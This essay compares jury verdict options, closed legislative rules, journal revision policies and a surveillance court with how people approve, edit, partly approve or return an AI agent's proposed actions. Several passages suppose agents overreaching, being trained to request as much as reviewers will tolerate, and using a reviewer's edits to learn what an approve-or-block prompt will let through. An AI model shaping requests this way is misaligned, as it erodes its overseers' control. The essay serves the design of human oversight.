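Jury research is one of the few fields where experiments have varied the options open to decision-makers. Psychologists have been changing the verdicts available to mock jurors since around 1970. The early work followed a trial over the Detroit riots of 1967, when three black men died in a police raid on the Algiers Motel. Ronald August, a white officer, stood trial for one of the killings. The judge told the jury to either convict August of first-degree murder or acquit him, with no lesser verdicts allowed, and the jury acquitted him. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* (Kaplan and Simon, 1972) reports that many lawyers blamed the judge's instruction.

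They also report an experiment, published in 1972, in which the psychologist Neil Vidmar gave simulated jurors a similar shooting case. Among jurors who could choose only between innocent and first-degree murder, 54% acquitted and 46% convicted. Among those who could also choose second-degree murder or manslaughter, only 8% acquitted and 8% convicted of first-degree murder, while more than four in five chose a middle verdict.

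Kaplan and Simon checked whether this held for a different crime and for different strengths of evidence. They gave 307 white undergraduates an account of a fatal traffic accident and randomly varied the available verdicts and the evidence against the driver. When the only guilty verdict was first-degree murder, 76% of the students acquitted. The share was 58% when the only guilty verdict was second-degree murder, 49% when it was manslaughter, and 44% when all three were available. About a quarter convicted of first-degree murder when it was the only guilty verdict, but just 1 of the 71 students who had all three chose it.

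The effect persisted when the evidence was strong. Among students who read that the driver was drunk and had run a red light, 9 of 21 acquitted when the only other verdict was first-degree murder, compared with 1 of 15 when all four verdicts were available. When the evidence was weak, about 94% acquitted regardless of which verdicts were available. Extra verdicts therefore mattered only when the students had some reason to convict. Similarly, extra answers are worth little to a reviewer when an action is almost certainly safe.

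The threshold rule predicts part of this. A heavier penalty makes a wrongful conviction worse, so jurors should want more certainty before they convict. Lundrigan, Dhami and Mueller-Johnson (2018) describe an experiment by Martin and Schum in which mock jurors required stronger proof when the charge was murder. But Kaplan and Simon told the students only the sentences attached to each verdict, not the legal definitions. Some of the students probably chose the punishment they thought fitting, and acquitted drivers they thought guilty because 25 years to life seemed too much.

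### Errors in both directions

The US Supreme Court considered the same problem in *Beck v. Alabama* (1980). Beck admitted that he had taken part in robbing an 80-year-old man, but said that his accomplice had unexpectedly killed the man. In most trials a jury could have convicted Beck of felony murder, which covers a death during a serious crime without requiring an intent to kill, but Alabama's death penalty law ruled that out. The jury had to either acquit him or convict him of intentional killing, which carried a mandatory death sentence, and it convicted him.

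The Court thought the missing verdict would sway real jurors, though in theory it shouldn't, because jurors who doubt the intent to kill must acquit. Some would convict because the defendant was plainly guilty of something, while others would acquit because he didn't deserve to die. Alabama argued that these effects would cancel out. The Court called this speculation and noted that juries had convicted 48 of the first 50 defendants tried under the law. Alabama replied that prosecutors brought only their clearest cases, which may well be true, and the Court didn't claim that the figure proved which way juries leaned. The Court objected to the uncertainty itself and held that the state could not impose a death sentence after such a trial.

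Alabama also pointed out that doubtful jurors could refuse to agree on any verdict, which would cause a mistrial and allow a new charge. The Court doubted that jurors would understand this option or trust it to end well. Agent users may likewise not understand or trust their option to return an action for correction if they can do so only by blocking it and then typing an explanation.

Without a middle verdict, Vidmar's jurors leaned towards acquittal, while Alabama's juries almost always convicted. For an agent's user, approving is usually the way to get the work done, so being forced to choose between approving and blocking probably leads to approval more often. This is a guess, and it would depend on how alarming the prompt looks.

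A clear standard may reduce the effect of adding another option. Koch and Devine (1999), in *Effects of Reasonable Doubt Definition and Inclusion of a Lesser Charge*, had 49 mock juries of four to seven students read an edited transcript of a real murder trial and deliberate to a unanimous verdict. Adding a lesser charge increased total convictions only in juries given no definition of "reasonable doubt". Telling jurors that they had to be "firmly convinced" of guilt led to more murder convictions. Jurors' individual views before deliberation followed a different pattern, so results from individuals may not apply to groups, or vice versa.

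### Scotland's "not proven"

Convicting on a lesser charge resembles amending an action, because the jury authorizes a milder version of what the prosecution asked for. Scotland's third verdict, "not proven", was instead an acquittal with the same legal effect as "not guilty", so it should not have affected whether an ideal juror convicted.

The largest test of a third verdict is the Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research*, for which researchers staged 64 mock juries in 2018. The jurors resembled the Scottish population, watched an hour-long film of a rape or assault trial, and deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Half of the juries had two verdicts to choose from and half had three. A total of 863 people deliberated. Before deliberating, 38% of those with two verdicts favoured guilty, compared with 28% of those with three. After deliberating, the figures fell to 31% and 22% respectively.

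Most of the support for "not proven" came from "not guilty". After deliberation, 69% of jurors with two verdicts favoured "not guilty". Among jurors with three, 14% favoured "not guilty" and 65% favoured "not proven". Conviction rates did not clearly differ (3 of 32 juries with two verdicts, 4 of 32 with three), but 64 juries are too few to detect anything except a large effect. Of the 26 three-verdict juries that acquitted, 24 did so by "not proven". Juries deliberated for an average of 45 minutes with the extra verdict and 46 without it, according to the Scottish Government.

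Earlier experiments were smaller and less realistic. Smithson, Deady and Gracik (2007), in *Guilty, not guilty, or …?*, concluded that "not proven" draws jurors away from "not guilty" more than from "guilty", which fits the later figures. According to the Scottish Government, one of the four studies published before 2018 or soon after found significantly fewer convictions with the third verdict. In that study, by Hope and colleagues (2008), 22% of jurors favoured conviction when they had three verdicts to choose from, compared with 35% when they had two. The Scottish Government describes the overall difference as only marginally significant, and the number of verdicts made a difference only when the evidence was of moderate strength.

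The "not proven" verdict made people less willing to convict, even though it had no separate legal effect. One reason is that many jurors took it to mean that the accused was probably guilty but the prosecution hadn't proved it, so they could acquit without calling the person innocent. About a third of the participants in Hope's research also wrongly believed that the accused could be retried after "not proven", despite having heard instructions saying otherwise. They may have seen the verdict as a way to hold the decision open.

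Agent menus contain answers of this kind, such as returning a deletion for correction, which blocks it as firmly as a refusal but probably feels less drastic. If reviewers behave like these jurors, most of those who choose this answer would otherwise have blocked the action, and some would have approved it. Offering it would therefore stop more harmful actions, but it might also delay more harmless ones. A reviewer who misunderstands an answer can also do damage, for example by attaching a comment to a "yes" in the belief that the agent will see it before acting.

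Scotland has now abolished its third verdict, "not proven". According to the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the change applies to new trials from 1 January 2026, the same date the majority needed to convict went up. *Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), the relevant part of the law, requires at least 10 of 15 jurors, where 8 used to be enough. Court records won't allow a clean comparison, because abolishing "not proven" might raise the number of convictions while the larger majority should lower it.

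### How far a verdict resembles permission to act

Lawyers disagree about how far to rely on mock jury research. Lorimer reports in *Mock jury research should not be the basis for reform* that the law reform group JUSTICE Scotland found the Scottish study interesting but not a sufficient basis for changing the system. People may also judge differently when nothing is at stake. In one experiment in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, Wilson and Donnerstein found that how appealing the defendant was influenced judgements of guilt only among people who thought the case was hypothetical. An agent's user is usually making a real decision, but it may not feel real after hundreds of harmless prompts.

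Scottish Legal News' *Lawyers oppose abolition of ‘not proven’ verdict* quotes the argument that a trial doesn't need three answers because it poses a yes-or-no question, whether the prosecution has proved guilt. An agent's proposal is often partly right. If a list of 4,000 records is 85% right, the reviewer can change the list, whereas a jury can't change what the defendant did. Amending should therefore be more useful at an approval gate than a lesser charge is in court. Mock jurors also had a fixed set of evidence, so these experiments don't measure the value of asking for more.

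The biggest limit of these studies is that nobody knew the right verdict. Vidmar's middle verdicts moved most jurors away from the extremes, but we can't tell whether those jurors were then more accurate. Researchers who test an agent's reviewers can avoid this problem by planting actions they know to be harmful or harmless, as Hossain and colleagues did.

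## How the allowed answers change what gets proposed

In real reviews, the answers a reviewer can give may affect what gets proposed, because proposers often know those answers and can shape their proposals to suit them. The mock trials could not test this effect, because researchers fixed the case in advance and the available verdicts could change only what the jurors decided.

### Asking for as much as will pass

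Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out what happens when one side writes the proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. They had in mind votes such as those on US school budgets, where officials propose a spending level and residents vote yes or no. If residents vote no, spending reverts to a level set by law, which may be last year's budget or zero.

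Suppose an agent asks permission to reorganize some of a company's ten folders. The agent wants to reorganize all 10, the reviewer wants it to reorganize 3, and a block means 0. The reviewer judges each outcome by its distance from 3. Reorganizing 6 folders is as far from 3 as reorganizing none, so a reviewer who can only approve or block accepts any request up to 6, assuming they approve when the two outcomes are equally good. An agent that knows this asks for 6 and gets it, which leaves the reviewer no better off than if the agent had done nothing. A reviewer who can amend the request cuts it to 3.

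The proposer's power depends on how bad a block would be for the reviewer. If the agent could still do 2 folders after a refusal, the reviewer would accept nothing above 4. If a block left a half-finished mess that the reviewer disliked as much as being 5 folders away from the ideal, the reviewer would accept up to 8. Romer and Rosenthal draw the odd conclusion that residents can be better off if officials may raise some tax without a vote, because voting no would then no longer threaten to close the schools. By the same logic, a user might gain from pre-approving a small, safe piece of the job.

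The 1978 paper suggested testing the model in Oregon, where the amount a school district could spend without a vote depended on its 1916 budget. The model predicts that districts with low 1916 budgets would now spend more, other things being equal, because a "no" vote would hurt them more. The test was still being developed when the paper was published, so this is a prediction rather than a finding.

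The argument holds only if the agent aims for more than the reviewer would choose and can predict what will pass. It is weaker when the agent is unsure what the reviewer will accept. If the reviewer's ideal is equally likely to be 2 or 3 by the agent's estimate, a request for 4 always passes, while a request for 6 passes half the time and yields 3 on average. The agent therefore does better by asking for 4, which is only 1 away from the ideal of a reviewer who prefers 3.

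Romer and Rosenthal also assume a single vote. Agents usually try something else after a block, so a patient reviewer can keep refusing until the agent asks for less. But reviewers can also be inattentive. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, and an agent facing reviewers like them could ask for far more than 6.

### Why a reviewer might give up the power to amend

The US House of Representatives sometimes votes on a committee's bill under a closed rule, which forbids amendments, instead of an open rule, which allows them. The House chooses its own rules, so a majority that accepts a closed rule seems to give the committee the power that Romer and Rosenthal describe.

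Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that the majority may get better information in return. One of their illustrations is a bill on farm subsidies, and the argument goes like this:

1. Farmers' incomes depend on the subsidy and on other sources of income that nobody can predict at first. The committee can find out about these, but has to bear the cost itself.
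2. The committee wants farm incomes to be somewhat higher than the House does.
3. Under an open rule, the House uses whatever it learns to set the subsidy it prefers. The committee therefore has a reason to make farmers' other income look low. The House expects this and discounts the bill, so it learns only roughly what the committee knows. The committee gains little from investigating and may not bother.
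4. Under a closed rule, the House has to choose between the bill and existing law. If existing law would turn out badly enough, the committee can write a bill that gives the committee exactly what it wants, and the House will still pass it. Because the committee keeps the benefit of its knowledge, it has more reason to investigate.
5. The House gets a better-informed law that leans towards the committee. It comes out ahead if the information is worth more than the lean.

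Their formulas show how the balance shifts. In the model, the unknown part of the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the House's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and what it wanted. These are its average losses:

| Gap between the committee's ideal and the House's | Nobody investigates | Committee investigates, open rule | Committee investigates, closed rule |
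|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.046 | 0.047 |

With a gap of 0.10, the closed rule halves the House's loss even if the committee would have investigated without it, but with a gap of 0.16 it helps only if the committee wouldn't have. Beyond a gap of about 0.2, the open rule is better in Gilligan and Krehbiel's result, whatever the investigation costs. If investigating costs more than the committee could gain under either rule, the committee stays ignorant and the choice of rule makes no difference.

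Having more than one informed adviser can also reverse the result. According to *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, when committees have differing interests, a legislature can make full use of what they know under an open rule, but never under a closed one. When their interests are alike, the closed rule does better. A reviewer who can consult a second adviser with the opposite leaning may therefore not need to give up amendments. Political scientists also dispute whether the House adopts closed rules to gain information or to help the majority party get its way.

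### Journals that stopped asking for revisions

An economics journal can usually accept a paper, reject it, or ask the author to revise and resubmit it, with no promise to publish the result. In 2007 Preston McAfee, a new editor of Economic Inquiry, let authors choose a "no revisions" option, under which the journal would either accept the paper as it stood or reject it.

McAfee wrote in *Edifying Editing* that referees had turned from judges into anonymous co-authors. In his experience, the first revision generally improved a paper and later ones made it worse. Referees who had asked for changes felt obliged to recommend the revised paper even if it had got worse. Authors had little reason to fix a problem before submitting if a referee was going to make them rewrite the paper anyway. Economic Inquiry's *No Revisions Policy* describes a feedback loop in which careless submissions and demands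 for rewriting encourage each other. Under the new no-revisions option, the editors ask referees only whether the journal would do better to publish the paper as it is or to reject it, and why.

If McAfee is right about carelessness, people submit worse first drafts when reviewers can return work for correction, but he gives no measurements of this. He reports that authors chose the no-revisions option for about 20% of submissions. Among these, at least a dozen papers that would clearly have received a request for revision were rejected instead, and half a dozen were accepted.

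Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2019), in *Is Scholarly Refereeing Productive (at the Margin)?*, compared 160 no-revisions articles with 669 ordinary ones that the journal published between 2009 and 2018. The journal accepted 15.9% of no-revisions submissions and 14.9% of the others, even though authors could revise only the ordinary ones. Perhaps the no-revisions papers were better when submitted. But more senior and more heavily cited authors were more likely to choose the option, which could also explain the no-revisions acceptance rate.

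After adjustment for differences such as length and field, the no-revisions articles received about 0.4 more citations a year than the others. The average for all the articles was 1.25. The advantage disappeared when the researchers tried to correct for which authors chose the option. Among ordinary papers, further rounds of refereeing brought no extra citations.

The clearest gain was in speed. Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, found that the slowest tenth of accepted papers took at least 17 months on the ordinary track and at least 7.5 months on the other track. They also found that papers at three top journals later received somewhat more citations if they had gone through extra rounds, but the evidence was statistically weak. Revision may be worth more where the referees are better. Wilson was Economic Inquiry's paid editor when the three wrote the 2021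 version of the paper.

AER: Insights, a journal of short economics papers that first appeared in 2019, also has no "revise and resubmit" option. It first either rejects a refereed paper or accepts it conditionally. The founding editor, Amy Finkelstein, said in the American Economic Association's *Introducing AER* (2019) that the journal would require only changes to the writing, which the author could certainly make. It wouldn't ask for a new test of the results, because they might fail it. AER: Insights' *Editorial Policy* now also allows conditions on the analysis if there is little doubt that the author can meet them, and typically gives authors eight weeks.

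AER: Insights accepts about 5% of submissions, according to Gentzkow's *Report of the Editor* (2024). Papers published in 2024 took an average of 34 weeks from submission to acceptance, up from 27 for those published in 2021. That is still far less than the average of more than two years that Hadavand and colleagues found at five leading economics journals. But the journal only takes papers of up to 7,000 words, so its speed isn't due only to the response menu. The Review of Economic Studies is starting a similar journal, with a first issue due in early 2027.

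McAfee's argument is about the quality of papers when they are submitted, which none of these figures measures. In a better test, the journal would assign the policy at random, and independent readers would grade the first drafts that authors submit under each policy.

### What carries over to agents

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, the committee investigates only if it gets something in return. An agent needs no such reward. If its instructions tell it to check how many of 4,000 customers have open invoices, it can run the query, and the user or the company pays for the computing. This mostly removes one of the two reasons for giving up the power to amend. The other reason is that a proposer may slant what it tells the reviewer, which would still apply if training had left the agent with goals that differ from the reviewer's.

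Agents sometimes overreach, as in the 52 real cases that Anthropic used to test its classifier. Training could lead them to ask for exactly as much as a reviewer will tolerate without their working out that limit, and the 52 cases don't show that they do work it out. Suppose reviewers approve 95% of requests to reorganize 3 folders and 60% of requests to reorganize 6. If a developer rewards the agent for each approval, training favours asking for 3. If the reward is one point per folder reorganized, asking for 3 earns 2.85 points on average and asking for 6 earns 3.6, so training favours asking for 6.

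If a reviewer cuts every request in half, an agent gains by asking for more, because asking for 6 gets it 3 and asking for all 10 gets it 5. Cutting every request to 3 removes that incentive. Amending therefore restrains an agent only if the reviewer works out the right scope independently of the request, which takes more effort than trimming by habit.

Training could also reproduce McAfee's feedback loop. Suppose a reviewer removes 600 wrongly listed customers from a deletion list, and the developer counts the finished job as a full success. The agent gets the same reward for a careless list as for a correct one, so the reward doesn't train it to make better lists. Developers could avoid this by scoring the list the agent first proposed. All of this is reasoning about how training would work, and experiments on agents could easily prove it wrong.

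### What a refusal, a reason and an edit teach

A reviewer's answer also shows the agent what the reviewer wants. Suppose the agent knows only that the reviewer's ideal number of folders is one of eight equally likely values. A yes or no can at best halve the possibilities, so the agent needs three well-chosen proposals to find the right number, but only one if the reviewer can edit the number directly.

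Real proposals differ in more ways than size, so an agent that is refused without an explanation has to guess what was wrong, as with the blocked password file. If a reviewer refuses to let an agent delete 4,000 customer records, the agent might try again with 2,000, including about 300 for customers with open invoices.

If the reviewer explains that customers with open invoices aren't dormant, the agent can correct this list and apply the same rule next month. An edit that removes the 600 names corrects this list exactly but leaves the agent to guess the rule. If most of the 600 live in one region, it might conclude that the reviewer wants to protect that region. A vague reason, such as "too many", is hardly better than a plain no. An edit with a specific reason would teach the agent most but take the reviewer longest.

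Reviewers can give reasons even when only two answers are allowed. Economic Inquiry's *Journal Policies* strongly encourage editors to explain every decision clearly. At the time McAfee wrote, every author whose paper had been accepted under "no revisions" had voluntarily used the referees' comments to improve it. An agent can't always do the same, because a comment on a "yes" in Claude Code comes too late to change the approved action and can only improve the next proposal.

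An informative answer is useful to an agent that only wants to get the job right, but it carries a risk if the agent wants more than the reviewer does. If the reviewer refuses a request for 8 folders, the agent learns only that the limit is below 8. If the reviewer edits the request to 3, the agent learns the reviewer's ideal number and can work out that the same reviewer would accept 6 if approving and blocking were the only choices. A reviewer who amends requests carefully in the morning but only approves or blocks them by the afternoon would then be easier to exploit than one who had never amended anything.

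## Amending a proposal: the reviewer's edits, partial approval and return for correction

A reviewer who wants the agent's deletion to go ahead but exclude the 600 customers with open invoices can edit the action, approve part of it, or return it for correction.

To rewrite the action, the reviewer edits the tool call. For example, if the call contains a database command that deletes the record of every customer who hasn't logged in for two years, the reviewer might add the condition that the customer has no open invoices. The reviewer has then written part of the command that runs, and nobody else has checked it.

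Partial approval works when a call contains a list of items, such as 4,000 customer numbers. The reviewer can approve only 3,400 of them, so everything that runs was already in the agent's proposal.

If the reviewer returns the deletion for correction, the agent draws up a new list, which the reviewer must also check before the agent deletes anything.

The best choice depends mostly on what the reviewer knows. Ticking names requires knowing which records are wrong, but not why. Returning the list requires explaining what is wrong without having to identify every record, which helps if the 600 are scattered and the reviewer has spotted only three. Rewriting the command requires knowing why the records are wrong and enough about databases to express that correctly.

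### What the software does with an edit

In LangChain's toolkit, a reviewer edits a call by giving a tool name and a new set of arguments. In the older mode, which is still the default, the reviewer can name a different tool from the one the agent chose. In a newer mode that pauses separately for each call, the reviewer can't change the tool.

The newer mode also checks that the edited call has the right form. In one of LangChain's examples, a reviewer changes where the agent will save a file but leaves out the file's contents. The software rejects the edit, identifies the missing field and keeps the call on hold so the reviewer can try again. For tools that describe their arguments in a looser format, the software shows the reviewer the expected arguments but doesn't check the edit.

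Checking that an edited action has the correct form does not test whether it is a good idea. If the check only requires a database command to be text, any text will pass. Suppose a company has an automatic rule against deleting more than 5,000 records at once. The agent's original command complies, but a reviewer who changes the cut-off from two years to one might delete 9,000. The rule catches this only if the developer has set it to run again after the edit.

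Next the tool runs, and the software returns the result to the agent. The agent's record of the conversation still contains the call it originally wrote. Without an explanation, it would see a request to delete 4,000 records followed by a report that 3,400 were deleted, and might conclude that something had failed. LangChain therefore adds a note to the result explaining that a human reviewer replaced the call on purpose, giving the call that actually ran, and instructing the agent not to issue the original again. Developers can reword this note or switch it off.

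### How an edit goes wrong

Even with the note, the agent may try to finish what it started. LangChain advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because a big change can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times or do something unexpected. It gives no figures for how often this happens. For example, an agent that still regards the 600 remaining customers as dormant might propose to delete them in a separate call. That wouldn't be a repeat of the original call, so the note doesn't clearly rule it out. The reviewer would see a smaller request that looks like tidying up, or no request at all if a standing rule already allows deletions.

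A reason for the edit would help, but LangChain's edit form has no field for one. A reviewer who wants to give a reason can instead reject the call with a message and wait for the agent to propose a new call.

Later steps in the agent's plan may also depend on the original action. Suppose the agent intended to delete the 4,000 customers and then remove them from the company's mailing list. If it copies the names from its first message, 600 current customers stop getting mail, including reminders about unpaid invoices. The reviewer corrected the deletion and had no reason to think about the mailing list.

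The edit can also introduce an error. A reviewer who means to add "and has no open invoices" might add "and has open invoices" instead. The tool would then delete the 600 customers the reviewer wanted to protect and keep the 3,400 dormant ones. Because the command is valid, no check of its form would catch the mistake.

Software faults can also make a tool run twice. If a reviewer answers several pending calls together in LangChain's newer mode and one answer is invalid, the tools for the others may run while the calls still appear to be waiting. If the reviewer then answers them again, those tools run a second time. This does little extra harm when the tool deletes records, but a payment tool would pay the same supplier twice.

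### Approving part of a proposal

Partial approval avoids some of these problems. If every approved record was on the agent's list, the deletion can't remove any record that full approval would have kept. Software can enforce this by comparing the two lists, and the reviewer doesn't have to write any commands. The reviewer can still tick the wrong records, but the result can't be worse than approving the whole list.

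That holds only if the parts of the proposal are independent. In another of LangChain's examples, a user asks an agent to archive old orders and then delete them, and the agent proposes a call for each step. The reviewer approves the archive and rejects the deletion, telling the agent to archive the rows first. This is safe, but approving only the deletion would destroy the only copy, which is worse than approving or blocking both calls. Software that offers partial approval should therefore show which parts depend on others.

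Health insurers often use partial approval. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Its insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research group. Of those, 73% were full denials and 27%, or about 1.1 million, were partial approvals, such as 10 therapy sessions when the doctor had asked for 14.

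Partial approvals made up about a quarter of the insurers' unfavourable decisions but only about 2% of all their decisions. Without that option, the insurers would have had to approve or deny each of those 1.1 million requests in full. The figures don't show which they would have chosen, whether patients who got 10 sessions did as well as they would have with 14, or how many doctors asked for 14 because they expected the insurer to cut the request.

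Requests for therapy sessions or customer records are easy to approve in part because they come in units, while a command to restart a server does not. Building plans fall in between, since an authority may permit the foundations before it has approved the rest.

### Returning a proposal, and how many rounds it takes

When plans break the rules, building authorities mostly return them for correction. If a staircase is too steep, the plan checker usually lists the violation rather than redrawing the staircase, and the architect revises the drawings and resubmits them. The architect remains responsible for the design and also knows what else a different staircase would affect.

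Returning a proposal for correction takes time because each revision must be reviewed again. The architect may overlook an item on the list, the new staircase may block a doorway, or the checker may notice a fault missed earlier. Suppose each revision has a 70% chance of passing. A returned proposal then needs about 1.4 revisions on average, and about 3% of proposals still haven't passed after three. If the chance is only 40%, the average rises to 2.5 revisions, and about 22% still haven't passed after three.

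A round of corrections that takes a builder days or weeks may take an agent a few seconds. Most of the effort then falls on the reviewer, who won't want to read a second list of 4,000 names. The software can reduce that effort by showing only what has changed. Suppose the agent removes the 600 customers but also runs its search again with a slightly different cut-off date, which brings in 200 new names. A comparison would show 600 removed and 200 added, so the reviewer could concentrate on the 200, which they would miss if they checked only that the 600 were gone.

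The agent also has to know that the reviewer wants another version. If a reviewer rejects a call without a message, LangChain tells the model that the tool didn't run and not to retry the same call unless the user asks. A cautious agent might then drop the task. LangChain recommends that rejection messages for consequential tools state whether the agent should give up, ask a question or try something safer. A reviewer who explains a refusal by writing "Customers with open invoices aren't dormant" needs to add "take them off and send me the new list" to return the proposal for correction.

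### When people could edit an agent's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest experiment on editing an agent's work. In it, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and setting an alarm. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study came out and is far weaker than the models in use now.

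He and colleagues divided participants into four groups, based on whether they could edit the plan (by adding, deleting, splitting or rewording its steps) and whether they could step in while the agent was carrying it out. Before each action, those who could step in chose whether to let it proceed, send the agent feedback and get a new proposal, or specify the action themselves by choosing a tool and filling in its arguments.

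The agent's initial plan was sound for three of the tasks and flawed for the other three. The researchers graded the final plans from 1 to 5. Ranges in the table below cover the two groups in each column.

| Task | Plan quality, no editing | Plan quality, editing allowed | Correct results, no editing | Correct results, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
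| Credit card payment (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| TV repair (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Alarm (sound) | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flights (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |

Editing clearly improved only the currency plan. The user wanted two transactions, but the agent had put both in one step. Because the software turned each step into a single action, the second transaction happened only if somebody split the step. At most 13% of the people who could have split it ended up with a correct result.

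Meanwhile, participants made all three sound plans worse. In the alarm task, this also reduced correct results from about 92% to 79%. Averaged over all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the quality of the plans and made no reliable difference to the results. These averages may slightly understate the harm, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans.

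Whether editing helps depends heavily on the quality of the original proposals. Letting people edit raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points on the currency task and lowered it by about 13 on the alarm task. If every proposal were like one of these two, editing would help on balance only if more than half were flawed, like the one in the currency task. This threshold is rough and isn't an estimate for agents in general, because it comes from the two tasks where editing had the clearest effects. But most of what a current agent proposes is fine, and people who can edit are tempted to improve it anyway, so offering the option could easily do more harm than good.

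People weren't good at telling which plans needed work. Between 79% and 97% of those who couldn't edit the plans trusted the flawed ones to produce a correct outcome, and being able to edit didn't reliably improve people's judgement. Their trust was sometimes justified, since the agent usually got the credit card payment right despite the flawed plan. One participant reported mostly leaving the plans alone because they looked fine.

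Intervening while the agent worked helped most on the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 5% of results were correct when nobody could intervene and about 22% when people could, so most people who could intervene still finished with a wrong result.

Participants much preferred fixing an action themselves to sending it back. They specified the action 445 times and sent feedback before an action only 91 times. They also sent feedback 163 times after seeing an action's result. He et al. examined 235 cases in which the agent had a sound plan but still got the wrong result. In 49% of these, the agent picked the right tools but got at least one argument wrong, which is the kind of error a small edit can fix. In a similar share, it failed to produce a valid action. Asking such a weak agent to try again probably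 looked like a waste of time, and people might be more willing to send work back to a current model.

The study compares people who could change the agent's work with people who had no say in it. None of its four groups was limited to approving or blocking actions, so it doesn't show whether letting reviewers edit as well is an improvement. Testing that would require a fifth group that could only approve or block.

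### Editing with a way back

A newer experiment used a better model and made edits easier to undo. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that ran mainly on Gemini 3.0 Flash. Pista pauses after each significant step, explains what it did, and shows the formula it used. The user can ask about the step or type a correction that applies only to that step.

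If a correction changes something that later steps depend on, Pista works out those steps again from the corrected version and keeps the old sequence as a separate branch. The user can switch between the two to compare them. Sabouri and colleagues added this after testing a simpler prototype with eight people. All eight found it useful to correct a single step, but five hesitated to do so because they couldn't predict what else would change.

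Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then did one financial task with Pista and another with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and summarized them. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 with the stripped-down version. They completed 53% of the required subtasks with Pista, compared with 50%.

So people noticed slightly more problems and achieved about the same results. With 16 participants, either difference could be chance. The count of problems includes some that the software pointed out, so the gain didn't come only from people looking harder. Corrections averaged 13 words, against 28 for a full new instruction, which suggests that amending one step takes less effort than starting the request again. As in the earlier experiment, nobody was limited to approving or blocking.

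Pista can change the spreadsheet first and ask afterwards because it saves the state of the sheet at every step. The same approach could work for the mailing list in the deletion example if the company keeps old versions of it, but not for sending an email, which can't be undone.

### Being able to edit makes people accept more

People often refuse to use a statistical forecasting model once they know it makes mistakes, even if they would make bigger ones themselves. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would be more willing to use one if they could change its forecasts.

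In one study, 288 people predicted how well high-school students had done on a maths test. They could rely on their own judgement or on a model that was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Among those who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. The second group made smaller errors on average, mainly because more of them used the model.

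The amount of control hardly mattered, as long as people had some. In a second study with 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't change. The share was 71% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2, even though an adjustment that small can barely reduce an average error of 17.5.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect when 280 people forecast demand for rental bikes. Showing them how the model worked made no significant difference. Some of the changes people made improved the forecasts. Of the 68 participants who forecast more accurately than the model, 67 could see its predictions.

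Getting people to accept the software was the aim in forecasting, because the model forecast better than they did, but it may be a drawback at an approval gate. Most of Anthropic's testers already approved a plainly dangerous command, and a reviewer who has corrected a file name may feel that the action is now under control and approve the rest. An edit option might therefore lead reviewers to catch fewer dangerous actions, even if every edit were an improvement.

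That is an extrapolation, because Dietvorst's participants decided only once, before 20 forecasts, whether to use the model. Their choice was more like deciding whether to use an agent at all than reviewing one of its actions. The effect could even help oversight if people who can correct an agent are less inclined to switch off its approval prompts.

### A court that changes more than it refuses

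The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides, mostly in secret, whether the government may wiretap or search suspected agents of foreign powers. It approves more than 99% of final applications, so critics have called it a rubber stamp. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, argued in a letter to the Senate that this figure leaves out most of the court's review.

The government normally sends the court a near-final draft at least a week ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff examines it, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The lawyer then tells the government the judge's preliminary view. The government can add facts, change its request, ask for a hearing, submit the application as it stands, or drop it. The 99% covers only the applications that the government submits after this process.

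Judges can amend in all the ways the reviewer of the 4,000 records can. They can redraft an order or shorten the surveillance, approve only some of the powers requested, or tell the government what is missing and wait for a better version. For certain large programmes, the law requires the judge to order the government to correct any defect within 30 days or stop. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reports that the court refused a new programme on drug trafficking in February 2025 and approved it that April.

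From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it. Walton counted changes to the information the government supplied and to the powers it received, but not corrections of typing errors. He also warned that deciding whether a change is substantial, and whether the court alone caused it, can be a judgement call.

The court system now publishes yearly counts that include drafts the government dropped after hearing that the court wouldn't approve them. The figures for 2024 come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, and the figures for 2025 come from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026). The table covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both.

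| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted without substantive change | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

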